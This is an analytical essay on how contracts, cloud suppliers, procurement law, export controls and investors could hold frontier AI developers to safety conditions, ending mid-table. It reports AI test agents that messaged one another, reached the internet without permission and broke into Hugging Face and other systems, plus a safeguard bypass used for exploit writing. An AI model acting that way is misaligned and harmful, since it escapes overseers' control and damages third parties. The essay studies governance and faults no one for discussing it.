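Microsoft has enforced its terms against a government. In September 2025 it disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after the *Guardian* reported that the military was using its cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft said it had reviewed its own business records and not the customer's content. The records supported parts of the report, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft's own monitoring had not prevented the use.

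Frontier developers sign individually negotiated contracts, which could contain stricter terms than these, but outsiders can read only parts of them. Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with its prospectus, but *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) found that the company had blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements. US rules allow this for information that a company keeps private and considers immaterial to investors, which might include a short safety clause.

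### What suppliers have asked for

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, had broader access. In January 2025 its staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, using documents it had ordered the companies to provide. The developers had promised to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services. The cloud companies had also obtained some exclusive rights, access to confidential technical and financial information, and rights to be consulted on certain decisions or, in some cases, to control them.

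A cloud company with those rights would already have much of what it needs to impose a safety condition. It could ask for test results along with financial data, and for consultation before risky releases as well as major business deals. The staff were studying competition, however, and worried that the partnerships would make it expensive for developers to switch suppliers and would give cloud companies sensitive information about their rivals. A competition regulator could see stronger supplier oversight as adding to these problems.

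Exclusivity has weakened since then. Microsoft was once OpenAI's only cloud provider. In January 2025 it accepted a right of first refusal on new capacity instead, and gave that up in October 2025, when OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. As OpenAI grew, it needed more compute than one supplier was willing to build, so Microsoft lost some control even though its sales rose.

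The visible conditions in Anthropic's contracts mostly reward growth. Rijo reports that Google's funding depends on revenue targets and Amazon's on units of computing capacity. Broadcom's agreement to accept notes instead of cash for chip rent also includes a penalty, which raises the interest rate from 9% to 13% on notes issued during a "Breach Period". On $10 billion of notes, the difference is $400 million a year. A supplier could add a failed safety audit to the events that raise the rate.

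### The clause about artificial general intelligence

One contract between a supplier and a developer tied the supplier's rights to how capable the developer's AI became. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, its commercial rights excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI. The clause was meant to keep AGI under the control of an organisation with a public mission instead of an investor.

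The board's decision could have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's best models, and OpenAI had a financial interest in the outcome. *The Information* reported in December 2024 that the companies had privately agreed on another definition, under which AGI was a system that could generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's early investors, about $100 billion. Because that definition depends on profit, a harmless but popular model could meet it even if a very dangerous one never did.

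In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to confirm any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would now last until 2032 even if OpenAI reached AGI, with safety guardrails for post-AGI models. The panel's confirmation could still end Microsoft's access to some confidential research and its share of OpenAI's revenue.

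The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI lost its remaining commercial effect in April 2026, when the companies amended the contract again. Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence until 2032, and OpenAI pays Microsoft a capped share of revenue until 2030 regardless of technical progress. No one else had a right to object to the change. The clause had decided who could profit from AGI and never required a safety test, but its history suggests how a capability threshold might fare in a private contract. The companies had trouble defining the threshold, needed a neutral party to judge whether it had been met, and removed it once they valued certainty more.

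### SpaceX's claimed right to reclaim computing power

On 6 May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). SpaceX had acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok models, so it was renting compute to a competitor. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, had called Anthropic "evil" three months earlier, but he now wrote that he had spent a lot of time with its senior staff and was impressed by their efforts to make Claude good for humanity.

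Musk added that SpaceX had kept the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's models took "actions that harm humanity". The programmer Simon Willison, who reproduced the posts on his blog, assumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm and called this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic.

No public document confirms that the contract contains this right. *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the right was missing from the press release and that it was unclear whether the contract included it. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission later asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the agreement, according to *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors). SpaceX argued against filing it on the grounds that either side could leave on 90 days' notice, the same newsletter reported in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026). Rijo's list of the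 contracts Anthropic filed doesn't include the SpaceX agreement either.

The companies have disclosed an ordinary right to end their agreements. Neither side can cancel during the initial periods, which end in January and March 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). After that, SpaceX can end the agreements with 90 days' notice for any reason, including a safety concern. A separate right to reclaim the compute would matter mainly if it applied during the initial periods or let SpaceX act in less than 90 days.

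Musk has also given a commercial reason for wanting the compute back. In late May, according to Telegraph India's *Elon Musk says SpaceX signed six-month Colossus AI lease agreement with Anthropic*, he said that SpaceX had asked for the short lease and might need the capacity if compute became "super tight". He promised not to leave Anthropic "hanging" and to give it a reasonable way out. Giving Anthropic that time would be sensible if SpaceX needed the chips for Grok, but much too slow if Claude were doing serious harm.

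SpaceX has so far supplied Anthropic with more compute, despite evidence of risk. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during misconfigured tests. Few people would say that this harmed humanity, but it might prompt a cautious supplier to ask for new safeguards. Their compute deal was worth nearly $45 billion in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By October, after several amendments, it was worth up to $120.5 billion, and Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month from December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Neither company has announced a safety condition attached to the extra capacity.

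The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya argued in November that if data centres became scarce, SpaceX could use the exit right to cancel the agreement and offer Anthropic a new one at two or three times the price. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), Musk replied that the term worked both ways, because SpaceX would earn less if compute became plentiful and cheap.

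The same scarcity would make a threat to reclaim the chips over safety concerns more believable, because SpaceX could find another tenant quickly while Anthropic would struggle to find another data centre. But scarcity would also give SpaceX its strongest commercial reasons to take the chips back, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether it had acted for safety or for profit. Reclaiming the chips wouldn't take Claude out of use, since Anthropic could keep running it on other suppliers' computers.

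### OpenAI and Cursor

Customers can depend on a model supplier such as OpenAI much as they depend on a chip supplier. Cursor sells a code editor in which programmers use AI models from several developers. On 28 August 2026, after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed doing so on 12 November.

OpenAI tied the decision to Cursor's new owner, which makes competition the most likely explanation. Continuing to supply Cursor would help a product owned by the maker of Grok. OpenAI might also worry that SpaceX could use its models' answers to improve Grok. Preventing a rival from copying a powerful model has some security value, but it also protects OpenAI's business. The 76 days between the announcement and the proposed date suggest that OpenAI wasn't responding to an urgent danger.

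Anthropic did something similar in June 2025, when it sharply cut another coding company, Windsurf, off from direct access to Claude amid reports that OpenAI would buy it. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and also mentioned limited computing capacity.

These decisions are evidence that suppliers will give up sales to enforce restrictions they care about, which in both cases concerned who owned the customer. A developer could also cut off a customer that removed safety filters or ignored misuse, and losing one customer would rarely threaten the developer's survival. A cloud company would lose much more by cutting off a frontier developer.

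### When the supplier needs the customer

*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that SpaceX earned $5.03 billion, or 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, from one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. Anthropic and Google together now provide more than half of SpaceX's revenue, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026).

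Microsoft similarly depends on OpenAI for future revenue. At the end of 2025, it had about $625 billion in contracted commercial revenue that it had not yet earned, and OpenAI accounted for about 45% of this, or roughly $280 billion. If OpenAI failed or left, Microsoft would have to find other customers for a large amount of planned capacity.

A supplier builds the data centre before it earns most of the rent. Antoine Chkaiban, an analyst quoted by Roytburg, estimated in May that the original deal would bring SpaceX $3 billion to $4 billion a year, including more than $2.5 billion in cash profit. The margin was high because SpaceX had already paid for the building and chips and only had to fund electricity and a small staff. If the tenant leaves, the supplier loses almost all of the rent and saves little. At the current contract's full rate, three months without a tenant would cost SpaceX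 about $9.3 billion.

Anthropic would suffer too. It used $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter, about half of its compute and infrastructure expense, though it didn't name the provider. Short-term compute costs more than capacity under long contracts, and Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to drop SpaceX first as its other data centres open. An unconfirmed account of a meeting with analysts said the arrangement would end by mid-2027, but neither side had given notice by mid-November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). SpaceX may therefore have the most leverage over the next few months, when the initial periods still limit its right to leave.

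Long contracts could reduce the cost to suppliers of enforcing safety terms, but they would need to specify who pays for computers left idle during a suspension. Anthropic has promised Amazon at least $110 billion over ten years, an average of about $917 million a month, and must pay any shortfall if it uses less. Suppose Amazon suspended service for three months because Anthropic had broken a safety term. If Anthropic still had to pay, Amazon would receive about $2.75 billion and Anthropic would have a strong reason to fix the problem. If the payments stopped, Amazon would bear the cost of enforcing the term. Partial suspension would also help, because a supplier could stop a new training run while leaving hospitals and businesses with access to existing models.

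### Developers that own data centres, and suppliers that compete

Google, Meta and SpaceX train models in data centres they own, so no outside cloud provider can set conditions on most of their work. They still depend on companies such as Nvidia and TSMC for chips. Google also rents some capacity, and has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month to use about 110,000 chips. SpaceX could impose terms only on the part of Google's work that uses those chips.

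Anthropic is moving in the same direction. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, partners provide land, power and buildings, and Anthropic leases the chips and facilities for its own use. It has also arranged up to two gigawatts of AMD capacity, with the first half due in early 2027. A company that provides only the building could require security inspections in its lease, but it would have less technical information than a full cloud provider and may know little more than how much electricity Anthropic uses. A chip lease may also give the supplier little control. Neither Broadcom nor Anthropic can cancel their chip lease except after a default, so Broadcom could remove the chips over a safety failure only if the contract counted that failure as a default.

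Amazon and Google have a different conflict of interest because they own large stakes in Anthropic, although their shares carry no ordinary vote. Amazon's stake was worth about $158 billion at the listing price. If a suspension reduced Anthropic's value by 10%, Amazon would lose about $16 billion on its shares, plus any lost rent and sales of Claude. It therefore has a strong reason to overlook a breach that mostly endangers other people.

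A supplier that competes with an AI developer is tempted to delay the developer's models. Google would lose money on its Anthropic shares if it delayed a new Claude model, but its own Gemini models might win customers during the delay. Google might also avoid a justified suspension because it could look like an attempt to slow a competitor. Anthropic warns that the incentives of Amazon, Google and Microsoft "may not be fully aligned" with its own.

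An outside evaluator could reduce this suspicion if the contract let a supplier suspend service only after the evaluator had found a breach. Anthropic has given six employees of METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, access to its internal tools and systems, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*. The contract could rely on their findings. The supplier would not need to see Anthropic's models or data, but it would need the relevant part of the findings unredacted. The current arrangement allows redaction of specified confidential information.

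## The legal limits on conditions

Amazon or Google could tie a supply contract to an evaluator's findings for almost any commercial reason, but a public body has less freedom. When a government attaches a condition to its spending, US courts ask whether it is choosing what to buy or regulating conduct that has little to do with the purchase. A government that is only buying can usually ask for what a private customer could. If it is regulating, it needs legal authority, and its rule must not conflict with other laws.

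### Purchaser or regulator

A Wisconsin law barred the state from buying from any company that had broken federal labour law three times in five years. In 1982 the state barred the manufacturer Gould for three years because of four labour rulings against the company's divisions. None of those divisions was in Wisconsin, and Gould no longer owned any of them. The state argued that it was only deciding how to spend its own money. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court called this "a distinction without a difference", because the law's only purpose was to deter violations that Congress had assigned to a federal board. The Court held that the National Labor Relations Act overrode the Wisconsin law.

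The U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Building & Construction Trades Council v. Associated Builders & Contractors* (1993), usually known as *Boston Harbor*. A Massachusetts agency had to clean up the harbour at an expected cost of $6.1 billion, under a court order that made no allowance for strikes. It required every contractor to accept a labour agreement that ruled out strikes for ten years. The justices unanimously upheld the requirement. It helped the agency finish its project, applied only to that job, and was one a private developer could have imposed. Wisconsin's law, by contrast, had penalised conduct unrelated to Gould's work for the state.

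In 1995 President Clinton barred federal agencies from contracts over $100,000 with employers that permanently replaced lawful strikers. He justified the order as a purchaser would, arguing that such employers had longer strikes and lost experienced staff. But federal contractors and their subcontractors employed about 26 million people, 22% of the labour force, and a bill to ban the practice everywhere had recently failed. The D.C. Circuit held in *Chamber of Commerce of U.S. v. Reich* (1996) that the order conflicted with the same labour statute. The court added in *UAW v. Chao* (2003) that a condition can be regulatory even if companies are free to do business elsewhere.

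A frontier AI developer couldn't win by citing these cases alone, because they depend on a labour statute and Congress has passed nothing similar for AI. The cases would matter more if Congress overrode state laws on frontier AI, as the bipartisan draft bill would for three years. A state that required safety tests in its own purchases would then have to show that it was acting like the agency in Boston rather than like Wisconsin.

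The conditions that federal agencies can put in contracts depend largely on how far the Procurement Act lets the president set purchasing policy to promote "economy and efficiency". The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Impose Requirements on Federal Contractors* explains that courts have sometimes accepted even an "attenuated link" between a requirement and those goals. In 2021 President Biden relied on the Act to require COVID-19 vaccination for employees who worked on federal contracts or shared a workplace with someone who did.

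The Eleventh Circuit (2022) held that Biden had probably exceeded his authority. Blank Rome's *Federal Contractor Vaccine Mandate Still in Limbo* quotes the court's main reason, that the Act's statement of purpose doesn't authorise "any administrative move that may advance that purpose". Mayer Brown (2022) notes that the court narrowed a nationwide injunction to protect only the states and the contractors' association that had sued. The Fifth Circuit also ruled against the mandate in December 2022. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in 2023, reasoning that vaccination would reduce absences, delays and cost overruns, but it vacated that decision after Biden withdrew the mandate. The Supreme Court has not settled the disagreement.

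According to Justia's *State of Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022), the injunction in the Eleventh Circuit case also stopped agencies from considering a bidder's compliance when they awarded certain contracts. An agency that uses the scoring preferences Tillipman expects, giving points for a measure instead of requiring it, therefore can't be sure of avoiding a challenge.

### Three clauses an agency might write

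Suppose an agency that is buying a language model considers three terms:

> 1. We may test the model we are buying and reject it if it fails a stated security test.
> 2. You will have every frontier model tested before you release it, including models we don't buy.
> 3. You will publicly support the administration's AI policy.

The first clause is easy to defend. It concerns the product and the agency's own risk, and private customers ask for similar tests.

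The second looks more like regulation, since the agency would be setting release rules for products that other people buy. The best defence of this condition is that an untested model can endanger the service the agency is paying for. One of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July was an unreleased prototype, so an agency could reasonably worry about any experimental model that runs near its data. But that worry supports a narrower clause, covering models that share systems with government data. It wouldn't justify requiring the developer to also test a video generator that runs on separate computers.

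A court that followed the Eleventh Circuit would probably reject the broad version unless Congress had authorised it, though a court that accepted an attenuated link might uphold it. The broad version would do the most for public safety, but it also gives an agency that wants to govern frontier development through purchasing the weakest legal footing.

The third clause fails for a different reason. Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, a government may not require someone to give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit, even one it had no duty to provide. In 2003 Congress funded organisations fighting HIV and AIDS, on condition that they adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Several groups objected that this would make it harder to work with sex workers, among the people they most needed to reach. The Supreme Court struck down the condition by six votes to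 two in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013).

The court distinguished between defining what a programme pays for and using the money to control speech outside it. An agency can pay a developer to write a leaflet explaining the administration's policy, and can specify how a chatbot for its own staff should answer questions, but it can't make the developer praise the policy on the developer's own blog. The 2013 case concerned grants, but the court had ruled in two 1996 cases about local governments that contractors have some protection when officials end their contracts because of their political speech.

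More recently, Texas barred state investment in financial companies that it believed were boycotting fossil fuels and made contractors promise not to join such boycotts. FOX 7 Austin's *Judge blocks Texas law prohibiting state investment in anti-fossil fuel companies* reports that Judge Alan Albright found that the law violated the First and Fourteenth Amendments. A company could lose business for criticising fossil fuels, and terms such as "any action" were too vague for it to know what counted as a boycott. A promise to "support" an AI policy has the same defect, because a chief executive who published an essay calling for slower development couldn't tell whether he had broken it.

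Some clauses will be harder to classify. Tillipman points to lawsuits over a certification about diversity programmes that the government began requiring contractors to make in 2025. Officials may describe such a term as a promise to obey discrimination law, while contractors may see it as pressure to abandon lawful policies. An AI clause on "ideological bias" could cause the same dispute if an agency applied it to the model a developer sells to the public.

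### Leaning on banks and cloud companies

Officials might put pressure on a developer's bank instead of making a demand of the developer itself. The Supreme Court considered this tactic in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran the New York department that supervises banks and insurers. According to the NRA's complaint, after a school shooting in 2018 she told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. She also sent banks and insurers letters urging them to consider how dealing with the NRA might harm their reputations.

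The court ruled unanimously that, if these allegations were true, she had violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise an organisation and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not threaten a company to punish someone else's speech. To distinguish persuasion from threats, courts consider the official's words and tone, whether the official had power over the company, whether the company understood the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences.

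A cloud company may take an official's hint seriously because it needs export licences, security approvals and federal contracts of its own. Suppose an official told a cloud company that its approval would go faster if it stopped renting chips to a developer that had criticised the president. The developer would have a strong claim. The claim would be much weaker if the official had asked for a suspension because thieves were copying the developer's model files, since that request concerns conduct and the official might have good reason to make it quickly.

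The hard cases involve a developer that is both outspoken and careless. In the two rulings on the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, judges considered largely the same events but reached opposite conclusions about whether officials had punished the company's speech or rejected its terms. The law is also unsettled on whether training a model to refuse certain requests is protected speech. If it is, *Vullo* would cover pressure to remove a safeguard as well as pressure to stop criticism.

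Causation would also be hard to prove. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, also decided in 2024, the Supreme Court dismissed a case about official pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the pressure had caused the companies' decisions. A bank that withdrew a loan could similarly say it had worried about repayment. Even a plaintiff who won might receive little compensation. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

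A safer way for officials to make banks take AI safety seriously would be for a bank supervisor to publish a rule requiring banks to assess the security of any borrower whose failure could cause them large losses. The rule would apply regardless of what the borrower said in public, and banks could challenge it openly.

### Conditions on permission to export

The government made two of its most striking bargains with AI companies as a licensor rather than a customer. The first was the June 2026 agreement that brought Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models back online. According to Spencer Fane, the episode began when researchers at Amazon got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. The Commerce Department then sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a formal notice that an item needs an export licence.

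Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. US export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country as an export, which explains why the letter applied to Anthropic's own staff. The Act also exempts export-control decisions from most normal agency procedures, including public comment, and from ordinary judicial review. The department could therefore act within hours, and a company had few ways to contest the decision.

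Anthropic's tests indicated that less capable models could do the same thing, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. There is also legal doubt, because a customer who uses Claude over the internet receives its answers, not the model. The Commerce Department had advised in earlier opinions that using software remotely, without downloading it, is not in itself an export. No court has decided whether the department could treat a frontier model differently.

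On 3 August five Democratic senators asked the administration which legal powers it was using, what standard a model had to meet and how a company could appeal. The letter restoring access had set no criteria for reimposing the controls. Anthropic's customers had received no notice before they lost the service.

But this bargain produced a safety measure that the government could test. Anthropic added a classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The government's testers at CAISI called it "extraordinarily strong", but CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the controls, so its assessment was not fully independent. Anthropic also promised to share information quickly about new ways around its safeguards and to set aside computing power for joint research. The classifier changed a model that the public uses, and nobody has yet documented a purchasing clause having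 that effect.

The second bargain had no comparable benefit. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China, in return for export licences. When asked about the agreement's legal basis, the White House said the Commerce Department was still working out the details. Nvidia told investors later that month that the government had published no regulation setting out the payment.

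Lawyers' two main objections were that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that the 2018 Act forbids charging a fee for considering a licence application. Supporters could reply that the companies had agreed to pay, so the money was neither a tax nor a fee. That argument is weak if a company can't sell without a licence and has to pay to get one.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that the government would take a 25% share of the revenue from selling a more powerful Nvidia chip, the H200, to China. The administration then used a different legal route, imposing a 25% tariff in January 2026 on certain advanced chips entering the United States. This would include H200s made in Taiwan that passed through on their way to China. Import tariffs have a recognised statutory basis, though a court might still ask whether this one works as an export tax.

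In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a property case, the Supreme Court held that a condition on a building permit must serve the same purpose as the restriction it replaces. Courts haven't applied this rule to export licences, but it helps to show how the two bargains differ. The Anthropic classifier would pass easily, since it addressed the weakness that had prompted the controls. The revenue share would fail, because a payment to the Treasury doesn't reduce any risk to national security from selling a chip to China.

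No court ruled on the terms of either bargain. The companies with the clearest right to sue had just received permission to sell, and suing would have put that permission at risk.

### When investors or suppliers agree on common terms

Private companies can set conditions without statutory authority, and the First Amendment doesn't restrict them. Their main legal risk comes from acting together. Safety terms would be harder to avoid if several suppliers asked for the same ones, but competitors that agree on the terms of trade may violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against anticompetitive agreements.

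The leading current case is *Texas v. BlackRock*. In November 2024 Republican state attorneys general sued the three largest index-fund managers, BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard. They alleged that the managers had used their shares in competing coal companies to cut coal production and had thereby raised electricity prices. In August 2025 Judge Jeremy Kernodle let most of the case proceed. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Shareholder Engagement Considerations in light of Texas v. Blackrock* (2025), the allegation of coordination was plausible because the managers had joined climate initiatives, made similar public commitments, met coal companies' executives and voted alike on disclosure.

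Vanguard settled in February 2026 without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay $29.5 million and to stay out of groups with climate-focused investment aims, according to ESG Dive. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Vanguard Settles on ESG* (2026) adds that Vanguard can no longer threaten to sell shares to encourage better corporate behaviour. Investors would need that threat to enforce many of the safety conditions they might set for an AI developer.

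BlackRock and State Street are still contesting the states' coal lawsuit. They argued in March that electricity buyers are too far removed from coal to claim for higher prices. Jarvis (2026), in *BlackRock, State Street Get State AG Coal Suit Trimmed*, reported that on 2 November the judge narrowed the case but let Iowa and Nebraska continue with claims on behalf of their electricity consumers. The trial is not due until 2028, according to NTD's *Vanguard, World’s 2nd Largest Fund Manager, Settles Coal Lawsuit With States*, and no court has yet found that BlackRock, State Street or Vanguard broke the law.

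An older case is closer to a cloud company's situation. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer complained that gas utilities refused to supply gas for its burner because the burner lacked a trade association's seal of approval. The manufacturer alleged that the association's tests were arbitrary and that competitors influenced them. The Supreme Court allowed the claim to proceed. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft agreed to deny computing power to any developer without a safety certificate, a developer that failed the test could make almost the same complaint, since all three sell competing AI products.

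Arguing that the agreement makes people safer is not enough either. In 1978 the court rejected an argument by an engineers' association that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings. It held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that companies couldn't overrule that decision among themselves.

Defenders of coordination have several good replies. Antitrust law forbids only agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. Banks that share a loan routinely negotiate common terms with the borrower, and companies in many industries write technical standards together. Since 2004 a federal statute has required courts to weigh the benefits of such standards against their harms when judging the work of qualifying standards bodies. *Texas v. BlackRock* concerns an alleged plan to sell less coal, whereas a security test might increase sales of AI if customers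 trust the tested models more.

The theory behind the coal lawsuit may also be too broad. PYMNTS's *Guilt By (Climate) Association* criticises it as imprecise and points out that competition authorities in most advanced economies have accepted some cooperation between competitors on sustainability. US authorities have not, and the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission filed a statement in the Texas case that largely supported the states.

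The risk depends largely on what the parties agree. If an independent body publishes a test and each lender decides for itself whether to require it, the arrangement looks like an ordinary standard. It would be safer still if the body let developers appeal and kept their competitors out of individual decisions. Suppliers would take a bigger risk if they agreed with one another to cut off any developer that failed. An agreement among developers to release fewer models or train them more slowly would be even riskier, because it would directly limit what they sell. Amodei's proposal that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress would therefore probably need government approval to be safe.

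The government can provide some of that protection. The Justice Department can say in advance whether it intends to challenge an arrangement, though this doesn't bind private plaintiffs or the states. The Defense Production Act offers an antitrust defence to companies that carry out voluntary agreements under government supervision. The Constitution also protects competitors who lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition. Large cloud companies that want every developer tested would therefore face little antitrust risk in asking Congress to require it, but could spend years in court if they imposed the requirement themselves.

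### What directors may agree to

Under the law of Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, a developer's directors usually run little risk of being sued by shareholders for accepting a costly safety condition. Courts rarely second-guess a decision by directors who were informed, had no conflict of interest and believed they were serving the company. A board could, for example, accept a covenant that delays a model by three months because it believes an accident would cost the company more than the delay.

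Directors of an ordinary company have less protection if they say they are putting the public ahead of shareholders. In 2010 a Delaware judge ruled against the two directors who controlled Craigslist. They had adopted a defence against eBay, a minority shareholder, partly to preserve the site's community spirit. The judge held that directors of a for-profit company can't defend a policy that openly aims not to maximise the company's economic value for shareholders.

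The law can also push directors towards caution. After contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people, the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the company's directors in 2019, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. By analogy, the directors of an AI developer should make sure reports of dangerous failures reach them. But the duty is mainly to set up a reasonable system and respond to warnings, so the board can still decide how much risk to accept.

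Directors of a public benefit corporation have more discretion. Delaware law requires them to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can say openly that they delayed a model to protect people who aren't customers. They could also sign a covenant that a purely profit-seeking board would find hard to justify.

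The same law also lets directors strike the balance the other way. An informed and disinterested board breaches its duty only if no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved its decision. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and in a listed company they must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million worth is about 24,100 shares. A pension fund could easily qualify, but to win it would have to show that the board had behaved almost irrationally.

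Investors and lenders have their own duties. A pension manager must act for the people whose savings it invests, so it should justify a safety condition by the losses the condition might prevent in their portfolio. In January 2025 a federal judge in Texas held that American Airlines had breached its duty of loyalty to employees by letting BlackRock's environmental and social aims influence their retirement plan, though he later awarded no damages. A manager that asks for outside testing of a frontier model could avoid much of this problem by recording how a serious accident would affect the fund's other holdings. The manager would find it harder to justify giving up returns to prevent harm that affects only people outside the fund.

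## Accountability gaps and proposals to close them

A fund manager answers to savers and a board answers to shareholders, but neither has to answer to a third party harmed by a developer's model. Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can impose a consequence. A developer that publishes a frank accident report has only explained its conduct. Rosenbacke and colleagues, drawing on work by the public-administration scholar Mark Bovens, call this answerability and argue that it becomes accountability only when the explanation can lead to a correction, a repair or a penalty.

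A loan makes a borrower accountable to its bank, which can ask questions and demand repayment. It makes the borrower accountable to almost no one else, and even a party to a contract can have little protection if it is the weaker of the two.

### How contracts leave people out

People can't tell whether a developer has broken its promises if they don't know what those promises were. Anthropic blacked out large parts of the supply agreements it filed with its prospectus. OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal without saying what type of agreement it was, as Tillipman noted at the time. Secrecy can also affect people who are directly subject to automated decisions. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, a memo by Kim and Kesari (2026) for the Federation of American Scientists, describes an Idaho agency that refused to disclose its formula for allocating benefits, claiming the formula was a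 supplier's trade secret.

Someone injured because a developer broke a contractual promise usually can't enforce that promise, even if they learn of the breach. Courts ordinarily hear contract claims only from the parties and from outsiders the parties meant to give rights to, and commercial contracts often state that no outsider has any. The injured person can still sue for negligence, but would have to prove that the developer was careless, whereas a lender that is party to the contract would only have to prove the breach.

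When a term is vague, the party that can act first usually decides what it means. The Pentagon could use OpenAI's model for a disputed purpose and argue about the word "intentionally" afterwards, in a process Tillipman expects to take months or years. A cloud provider that may suspend service over "harm to humanity" could likewise take a developer's models offline before any judge considers what the phrase covers.

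The parties can also privately amend a term or overlook a breach. OpenAI made its surveillance terms stricter after a public backlash, and Tillipman notes that no formal legal or governance review prompted the change. A later amendment could weaken the same terms without being made public.

The people an AI system will affect rarely get a say before the parties sign the contract. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) points out that contract negotiators, not legislatures, are deciding whether AI may kill without human oversight. Much simpler software has already caused serious harm under contracts that its subjects never saw. In 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency hired a company to build an algorithmic fraud detection system. Over two years the system wrongly accused more than 34,000 people, and 93% of its accusations were false.

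Kim and Kesari found no meaningful terms on transparency, bias testing or independent audits in that contract or its replacement. Such terms made up only a few percent of the provisions they studied in three states' AI contracts. The people accused in Michigan had to go to court, where a class action led to a $20 million settlement. If all of them had shared it equally, each would have received less than $600.

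Flaws in one state's AI contract can spread to other states. In a national dataset that Kim and Kesari cite, states made more than 80% of their AI contracts through a joint purchasing programme, in which one state negotiates terms that others adopt. The average contract ran for seven years, so an omission could last through many generations of AI models.

Some buyers want to check a system but don't know how. Officials in Arkansas, for example, couldn't explain the details of a model that determined people's Medicaid benefits. A bank or pension fund would have even more trouble judging a frontier model's hacking ability.

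A contract also doesn't protect people from the models of developers that never sign it. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that a signatory facing a costly halt can withdraw, restructure or move the work to a country where the contract doesn't apply. Once a developer has published a model's weights, an outside supervisor has no single company to supervise.

### Who could have acted in the Hugging Face intrusion

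The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking an OpenAI test of hacking ability. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026).

- **Late May:** An OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission.
- **5 July:** Security staff opened an investigation after the agents had caused an outage. The leaders in charge didn't know about the message board or understand its importance, and tests soon resumed.
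- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack.
- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. This detail comes from Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.
- **19–20 July:** A security alert led OpenAI to its own agents, and it connected them to the attack.
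- **21 July:** OpenAI disclosed its responsibility.

Agents were still attacking OpenAI's internal network on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement. Hugging Face could block them from its own systems but could not end the tests.

| Party | Right to be told | Right to stop the activity | Right to compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's investors | Terms unknown | Terms unknown | Terms unknown |
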